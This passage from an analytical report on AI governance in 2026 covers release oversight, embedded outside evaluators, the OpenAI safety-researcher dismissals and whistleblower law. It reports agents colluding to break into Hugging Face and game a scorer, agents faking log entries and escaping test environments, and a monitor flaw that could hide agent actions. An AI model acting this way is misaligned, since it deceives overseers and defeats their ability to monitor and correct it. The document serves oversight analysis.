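The Deployment Safety Board could apparently refuse permission for a release, but it could not stop a product team that did not ask. A technical barrier would have worked better than a rule. For example, OpenAI could have kept the model's weights off Microsoft's product servers until the board approved the release in writing.

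There is no clear public evidence that the joint board still operates. OpenAI now reviews releases through its own bodies, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a separate "central pre-release oversight process" at Microsoft. If the board has ended, Microsoft has lost a formal say in OpenAI's launches, though it can still refuse to sell a model it considers unsafe.

### Amazon's senior executives

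Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025. It covers three dangers: offensive cyber operations, the automation of AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

If a test shows that a model has crossed a critical threshold, Amazon's testing team reports this to the senior vice president in charge of the developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews the plan for safeguards and has to approve them before deployment. The leadership then reads a second report, on how well the safeguards worked, before making what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision".

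This chain is clearer than xAI's or Google's because Amazon identifies the executives who receive bad news. The security chief and the lawyers do not run the team that built the model, so they have less reason to play down a finding. But Amazon does not say which of its senior leaders decide, or what happens if they disagree. The framework does not give the board a role in releases or give outside evaluators a right to see a model before launch.

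### Shareholder proposals

Investors can raise these gaps at the annual meetings of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under thresholds the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set in 2020, an investor can file a proposal after holding $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Each investor may submit one proposal of up to 500 words, usually at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, which lists what shareholders will vote on.

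The company can leave out a proposal if, for example, it concerns ordinary business such as the design of one product. Filers therefore tend to ask for a report or a board committee. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could exclude a proposal. In November 2025 the staff said they would stop answering most of these requests for the coming season, which left companies freer to decide for themselves and filers with little recourse except a lawsuit.

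Almost all such proposals are requests, so the board can ignore one even if it wins. They have usually lost at these four companies:

- At Microsoft in December 2023, about 21% of votes supported a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. A year later, more than a third supported a report on how the company obtains training data.
- At Alphabet in 2024, about 18% supported a report on misinformation.
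- At Meta in 2024, about 17% supported a similar report.
- At Amazon in 2024, about 10% supported a new board committee on AI.

The Meta result is misleading without the share structure. In 2025 Meta had about 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and about 340 million Class B shares with ten votes each. Zuckerberg owned nearly all the Class B shares, so he had about 3.4 billion of the 5.6 billion votes.

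Suppose a proposal asks Meta to create a board committee that can delay a model, and every shareholder votes. Zuckerberg controls 3.4 billion votes and opposes it, while other shareholders hold 2.2 billion. If 80% of those 2.2 billion votes support the proposal, it gets 1.76 billion votes, or 31% of the total, and fails. Even if all 2.2 billion supported it, it would get only 39%.

The 17% support in 2024 was therefore about 43% of the votes Zuckerberg did not control, assuming everyone voted and he voted against. The actual share was probably higher, because some small shareholders never vote.

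Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes, also through shares with ten votes each, so they can defeat any proposal if they agree. Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share, so a low result at those companies reflects a real lack of support, especially among the large investment funds that hold much of their stock. Advocates who want to win a vote should probably start at Microsoft. At Meta, a proposal is mainly useful for showing how much the other shareholders disagree with Zuckerberg, and the company could make this easier to see by publishing the result with and without his votes.

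### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, the leading French developer, and the main Chinese companies disclose less about who decides, and none of the twelve frameworks that METR counted is theirs. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance, but outsiders cannot tell from this who approves a model. Zhipu and another developer, MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their directors' names are public, though it is still unclear whether those directors review releases. Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes a security assessment. None of the four American companies has given outsiders that much power, but the assessment has mostly concerned the content of the chatbot's answers. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights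 of many of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can then test these models without permission, but the models can no longer be withdrawn.

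## Outside assessors inside the companies: the pledges and contracts of 2026

Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a closed model before its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations METR has carried out since March 2023. METR worked with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, on twelve of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with published weights, so METR did not need the companies' help.

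In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The agreements let outsiders inspect parts of the company that ordinary testing never reaches, but with much less access than an employee has.

### Testing before a release

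In ordinary pre-deployment testing, a developer gives an outside group access to an early version of a model, and the group runs its own tests and reports back. OpenAI described this process for o3, a reasoning model from 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). The company gave testers the launch candidates and some early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. The testers included METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes.

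Apollo Research specialises in studying models that deceive their developers. Its *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol covering strategic deception and sabotage.

OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Because the agreements are voluntary, they do not give either institute a right to see a model that the company wants to withhold.

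Testers often have little time. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, about half the 30-day maximum that Demis Hassabis has proposed. There is no known minimum, so a developer in a hurry can offer less.

What testers may publish depends on their agreement with the developer. METR worked on GPT-4 and an early Claude model under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the laboratories. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that no one formally expected the results to inform a release, and that the work should not be thought of as an audit. METR's terms have since improved. It now publishes summaries of its evaluations, though Anthropic could edit the one on Opus 5.5.

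OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. The chief executive can still approve a launch after an unfavourable assessment.

A company can launch a model before outside testing is finished. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. These claims may be true, but the public had only OpenAI's word for them. It would be easy to write a rule requiring the last outside test to cover the version customers will get, though the rule might add a few days' delay whenever a developer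 changed a filter.

Outside testing also carries risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations at two external testing partners. Such evaluations sometimes use lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do. Developers can fairly cite these incidents when they insist on controlling where and how outsiders test.

Tests just before launch come too late to catch a danger in training or internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before acting), and shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved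 what confidential information METR could make public.

That exercise turned up 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped their test environments, and others had tried to hide what they had done.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave METR a chance to investigate one such incident closely. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

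OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, starting on the evening of 29 July. They came back on 5 and 6 August to ask how OpenAI had put its data together, and on 15 and 16 August because they had complained in their second draft that the data was incomplete. OpenAI responded with a fuller set of transcripts. Draft reports therefore gave the investigators some leverage, since OpenAI could see which gaps they were going to mention.

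They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI had reported that its agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. The investigators came to a different conclusion. Many agents had mistakenly received impossible tasks, because nobody could break into the target software in the required way. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

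The agents had already worked out how to produce the "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by a shortcut. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that transcript check.

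If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, hiding them better might have been enough to prevent this behavior, but agents that cooperate to deceive whoever grades them are a much more general problem.

The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, some entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run. These fakes were all small, but outside assessors rely heavily on logs and may in future have to check whether a model has altered them.

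Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents in training were out of scope, so they could not judge whether management had responded well. They also report that a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. If all three investigators were on site for all six days, each had about 72 very long transcripts to get through per day. They handed most of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt later described on X as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

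OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. The investigators' private version contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. In return, METR could open the report by stating whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description in the text. METR stated that OpenAI had not. This seems a good compromise, because readers can't see what was removed but do learn whether METR objects.

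The investigators also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator who refuses a company's money can still need its goodwill, and only a right of access that does not depend on an invitation would fully solve this. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong demanded full editorial independence and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

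On 28 July, a day before its staff arrived at OpenAI, METR had set out what it wanted from such investigations. According to The Decoder, it proposed that investigators first establish what the agents did and how they reasoned, and then trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which would require access to training data and the ability to run the models. The Hugging Face report mostly covers the first part.

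### Three weeks testing the monitors

A second exercise overlapped with the first. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

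They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they did not verify the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October, more than two months after the exercise ended. Unlike in the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, although they expected more openness in future. Secrecy makes some sense because a detailed account of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help an attacker, and perhaps a model that read it, but this reason becomes weaker once the company has fixed them.

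### The pledges of 12 September

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He called for permanent access for independent outside auditors and named METR as suited to the work, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Anthropic committed to providing such access without waiting for competitors. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

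Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems.

The phrase leaves room for interpretation because employees have different levels of access. A recruiter, for example, cannot open the training code. But most research staff can message a colleague without asking permission, follow internal discussions and look into something they had not planned to. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period, would need much the same freedom to find problems that management has not noticed.

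### What Anthropic has done since

Around the time of the pledge, Anthropic announced an eight-week investigation by METR into four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports these terms and adds that METR could continue for "as much time as it deems necessary". An open-ended investigation is much better than one with a fixed length, because the company under scrutiny cannot wait for it to end.

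Anthropic later wrote that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was in early discussions with several other organisations. METR's eventual reports will be better evidence than Anthropic's own description of how much the team could see.

METR has also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. It posted the first, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, on 20 October, and the second, on the risks of automated research, on 5 November. Both appeared after management had approved the report.

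Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. Its evaluators may do honest work, but a damaging report could lose Accenture business worth far more than the evaluation contract.

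Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

METR does better on funding. It refuses money from the AI companies it evaluates and from their employees, and raised about $71 million from donors in six months, according to Infobae. Critics instead point out that several of its staff used to work at the laboratories and that some of its donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded research on AI risk. Some critics worry that these ties could make METR too friendly to former colleagues, others that they could make it too worried about catastrophe. The first concern is more relevant to an assessor, and it is hard to avoid because most people who understand frontier training learned about it at a frontier developer.

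No comparable pledge from Google, Meta or xAI is publicly known. In October, Tom's Guide named only OpenAI and Anthropic as having committed to embedded evaluators. Google and Meta had shared internal models for METR's cross-company report, xAI has given METR access to its models, and Mark Zuckerberg has endorsed independent evaluation. None of these steps places an outsider inside the company with access close to an employee's.

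### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are research organisations that build tools for understanding AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. According to thezvi, OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge.

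The table lists the main terms, mostly from the parties' announcements, which thezvi quotes at length. "Unclear" means there is no clear public information on that point.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
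| Team | Six people | Unclear | Unclear | Interpretability researchers, number unclear |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and monitoring records, all from one run | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Models' internal workings, through Goodfire's own platform |
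| Talking to staff | Approved staff; for others, OpenAI must be involved | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction and publication | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not just because it is unfavourable | Unclear | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses | Will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

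Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Its team will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are useful to test because a single good counterexample would refute any of them.

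Confirming the claims is much harder, especially the one about internal use. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. Even if Apollo finds nothing, a model may have misbehaved in a month the agreement does not cover. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo promises to list the questions it could not assess, which should stop readers from assuming that a narrow search ruled out misbehavior.

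The rule on conversations is unusual. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and gives it a reason to answer, since a published refusal would look bad. But Apollo could not tell readers what the engineer had said, so they would not know whether OpenAI had refused to confirm something trivial or alarming.

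METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run it is assessing. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of its monitoring, but the two sides have not settled the scope.

Transluce is checking the tests themselves. Its planned return in 2027 may be the most important part of the four agreements for release decisions, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results influence those decisions. The first assessment does not cover this influence, and the plan for 2027 is so far only a shared intention.

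Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix unwanted behaviour during training, which may well make the models safer. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is evidence of some independence, but OpenAI should probably not count a company it reportedly considered buying among its independent assessors.

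### METR's proposal and its contract

METR had published its own plan in October. It covers three questions about a developer's internal work: how badly its models may be misaligned, whether its agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. To answer the first, METR wants to analyse a developer's internal incidents and find out whether training has merely hidden evidence of worse misalignment.

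Training can hide problems. If a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it cheating, the model may stop cheating or may learn to cheat in ways the monitor does not detect. The monitor's records would look the same in both cases, so an outsider has to experiment with the training process, as well as read its results, to find out which happened.

METR proposed that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones. That access would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

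The November agreement covers much less than the proposal. METR gets checkpoints and records from a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than the proposal, which describes a broad survey of misalignment. If the two sides agree on the assessment of monitoring, it could answer part of METR's second question. Nothing announced in November addresses the third question at OpenAI, although METR has reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the same risk.

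Starting with a single run is reasonable, since new behaviour would probably appear first in the largest one. But the Hugging Face attack involved several models, shared infrastructure and a badly constructed test, and an assessor confined to one run could easily miss such a combination.

### Is this employee-like access?

Most critics think it is not. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in a report carried by WXPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots," she said. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list gets in touch, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so few employees with a serious concern would want to raise it that way.

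In many cases, OpenAI also gets to approve each member of the research teams, according to Mother Jones. Together with the approved list, this lets the company influence both who asks the questions and who answers them.

Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's scope "extremely narrow". Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed before the announcement, recalled watching outside auditors bargain with the company for small improvements in access. He wrote that when he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer.

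A more fundamental criticism, from thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They all study models, tests or monitoring. An assessor could finish without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed a launch, or whether management had overruled the group. Anthropic at least has an outside firm check about once a year whether the company follows its policy's main procedures.

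OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list and can seek official statements about things they have heard informally.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the field of outside assessment as young and notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Its members also differ in what they want from assessments. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. CNA reports that developers also worry that evaluators who visit several companies could carry secrets to a rival. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using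 public models. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

But these worries justify some restrictions better than others. OpenAI has good reason to vet visitors and keep its devices on the premises. It has much less reason to control assessors' conversations with staff, because an assessor who has already read its source code learns few more trade secrets from a worried engineer. Slack is harder to open because it also contains personal and legal matters, but OpenAI could give assessors access to the channels about training, monitoring and incidents.

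The lack of a standard is also a weak excuse, because Altman had set one himself nine weeks earlier. OpenAI could have called the November agreements a first step towards that standard and given a date for the next step. Calvin and thezvi regard the collaborations as worthwhile if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

### Where the findings go

Goodfire reports its findings mainly to the researchers who train the models. They are best placed to fix a fault quickly, but they do not decide on releases. Apollo will report to the public, subject to redaction. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, so outsiders may never learn of a weakness in the tests of an internal model.

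OpenAI has mentioned its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in connection with the assessments, according to Infobae. Whatever its role in them, the SSC can require information from management, so it could ask for the full reports. It would be better if assessors sent them directly to the directors. Paul Christiano would be a well-informed reader, since METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center while he led the center. He would also be judging the work of an organisation he helped create, so the other members have reason to read the reports too.

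As far as is known, no one at OpenAI has a duty to act on the assessors' findings. Management may fix a fault, as it says it did after the monitoring exercise, or decide that the risk is acceptable. The SSC could halt a release because of an assessor's report, but the assessors cannot make it consider doing so. They can publish what their agreements allow, and METR and Apollo could refuse to come back, though that would leave OpenAI with fewer critics inside the company.

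## Staff: the OpenAI dismissals and the channels for raising concerns

Employees can see a problem months before an outside assessor arrives, but management may not act on what they report. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to meet the release schedule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cite the New York Times.

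In late October, OpenAI reported that in a replay of the breach, its new monitors had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Catching an attack is easier when engineers already know what it looked like, but the result still suggests that the two employees had pointed to a fault OpenAI could have fixed.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni worked with people at other companies on keeping models "monitorable", meaning that humans can read a model's chain of thought and notice when it plans to misbehave. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI until safety research catches up,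 according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The dispute grew out of a worry about new model designs that reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Such models could be more capable and much harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and removed company secrets before sending him a copy.

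On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI started looking for the report's source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, describes how security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to auto-delete. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

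Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. Balesni says he heard in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

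Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and her phone mixed the executive's mail with her own. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she told the executive immediately and did not share the contents.

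On 8 October the three published their letter to OpenAI's board, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They did not ask for their jobs back. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* lists three recommendations: OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. The three also complained that their former colleagues no longer knew what they were allowed to do. OpenAI had been writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation, so Korbak believed he was acting within the rules in force at the time.

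### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's research leaders replied in a note on 9 October. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

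OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company's phrase "pattern of misconduct".

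OpenAI had good reason to investigate. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and a leaked design could help a less careful competitor. Self-deleting messages remove evidence of whether a leak took place. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. He may be right about private conversations, but a company can reasonably want a record of what its staff tell an outsider about unreleased models. It can also have a fair reason to keep personnel matters private, even when silence makes it look worse.

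OpenAI's research leaders also agreed with the three dismissed researchers on monitorability and outside assessors. The three had feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but it signed an agreement with METR on 16 November. The agreement gave METR much narrower access than Sam Altman had pledged in September.

### What remains unproved

OpenAI has not publicly identified a document, message or recipient showing what the three mishandled, and the three say it gave them no written explanation. They deny being The Information's source, as does Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired. Nobody has publicly proved who leaked the design or that The Information's report was accurate.

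OpenAI's reason for dismissing Wang is especially unclear. She says it was her access to an inbox, but the company's spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the access, but if so, it has not explained what.

Retaliation is also unproved. Balesni wrote that he believed the three were "fired for prioritizing safety" over OpenAI's near-term corporate interests (Associated Press, 2026). He later said part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". A real breach of the rules would not rule out retaliation, because a company may punish a breach more harshly when the employee has been troublesome. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other people it questioned. If someone used Signal in the same way, never campaigned for anything and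 kept their job, the case for retaliation would be much stronger.

None of the four bodies that received the letter is known to have answered it. Besides replying, the SSC could ask management for the investigation file, and its two machine learning specialists could judge whether the information the three shared was sensitive.

The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. No public answer is known, nor is any legal claim by the researchers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and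 public nuisance law, so it would not settle whether the dismissals were lawful.

### Reporting channels inside the companies

All five companies in the table have some rule about raising concerns, but they differ in who receives a report. "Unclear" means there is no clear public information.

| Company | Main channel | Anonymous reports | Route to the board | Promise against retaliation | Published rules |
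|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, legal staff or an integrity hotline | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Full policy |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | Yes | For reports about the RSO; the RSO also reports serious cases | Yes | Main terms, in its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google | A general ethics helpline | Yes | None known for AI risks | Yes, in its code of conduct | Code of conduct |
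| Meta | An internal team, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer | Yes | None known for AI risks | Yes, in its code of conduct | Outline in its AI framework |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Mentioned briefly in its 2025 framework | No full policy known |

Publishing a whistleblowing policy matters because employees usually want to know who will read a report before they send it. In its summer 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that, of the seven companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full policy. OpenAI did so after the press exposed its restrictive exit agreements. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's conduct with what it promised in writing, which is much harder with xAI.

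Anthropic's process is the most closely tied to a safety framework. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) that the company may have broken the policy. The company must investigate and, if the report is right, correct the problem and document what it did. The RSO regularly tells the board about serious cases and overall trends. If a complaint concerns the RSO, staff can take it to one or more directors instead.

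The exception for complaints about the RSO is sensible but too narrow. Anthropic's chief executive and the RSO approve Risk Reports together, so a complaint to the RSO about the chief executive may well concern a decision they made together. If Jared Kaplan is still the RSO, he and the chief executive are also co-founders. Anthropic could let staff send any report straight to the board's safety and risk committee, whose two members do not work for the company.

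Meta has a similar problem, since Alexandr Wang receives reports about models his own teams built. Complaints to Google's helpline at least don't go to the person they concern, but the helpline covers everything from expenses to harassment, and the people who answer it may not recognise a serious flaw in a test of a model's biological weapons risk.

A rule about what staff may share with outside evaluators might have prevented the dispute at OpenAI. When Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" in the autumn, it told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. An Anthropic engineer therefore knows that she can discuss a failed monitor with METR but not the design of the next model. Korbak wants companies to adopt similarly clear rules. These would also protect company secrets, because employees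 could no longer claim that nobody had told them the limits.

### What California protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, and from using contracts or policies to prevent such reports. It also requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports in which they are accused of wrongdoing.

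This gives staff a way to reach the board even if their company has not published one. But a model may be released before the quarter is up, and the law does not require directors to act on what they read.

The protection applies only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for cyberattacks would normally qualify, but a salesperson who overhears that someone hid a test result probably would not, and neither would a contractor.

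The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something the law lists, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control. A privacy fault like those in Meta's Muse agent would not qualify. Other Californian law protects employees more broadly when they report suspected violations of the law.

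An employee can make a protected report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and private evaluators are not on the list.

An employee who sues must show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose Balesni could show that his internal warnings about monitorability were protected and contributed to his dismissal. To win, OpenAI would then have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private, because a vague reference to a breach of trust would not meet this standard.

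But the first step could be difficult. Balesni was warning about designs that would make future models harder to monitor, and a court might consider that too general to be a "specific and substantial danger". Korbak's complaint that METR was getting too little access might fail for the same reason. SB 53's protection is much clearer for an employee who reports that a model is dangerous than for one who argues that the company should let outsiders check it.

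### Trade secrets and outside evaluators

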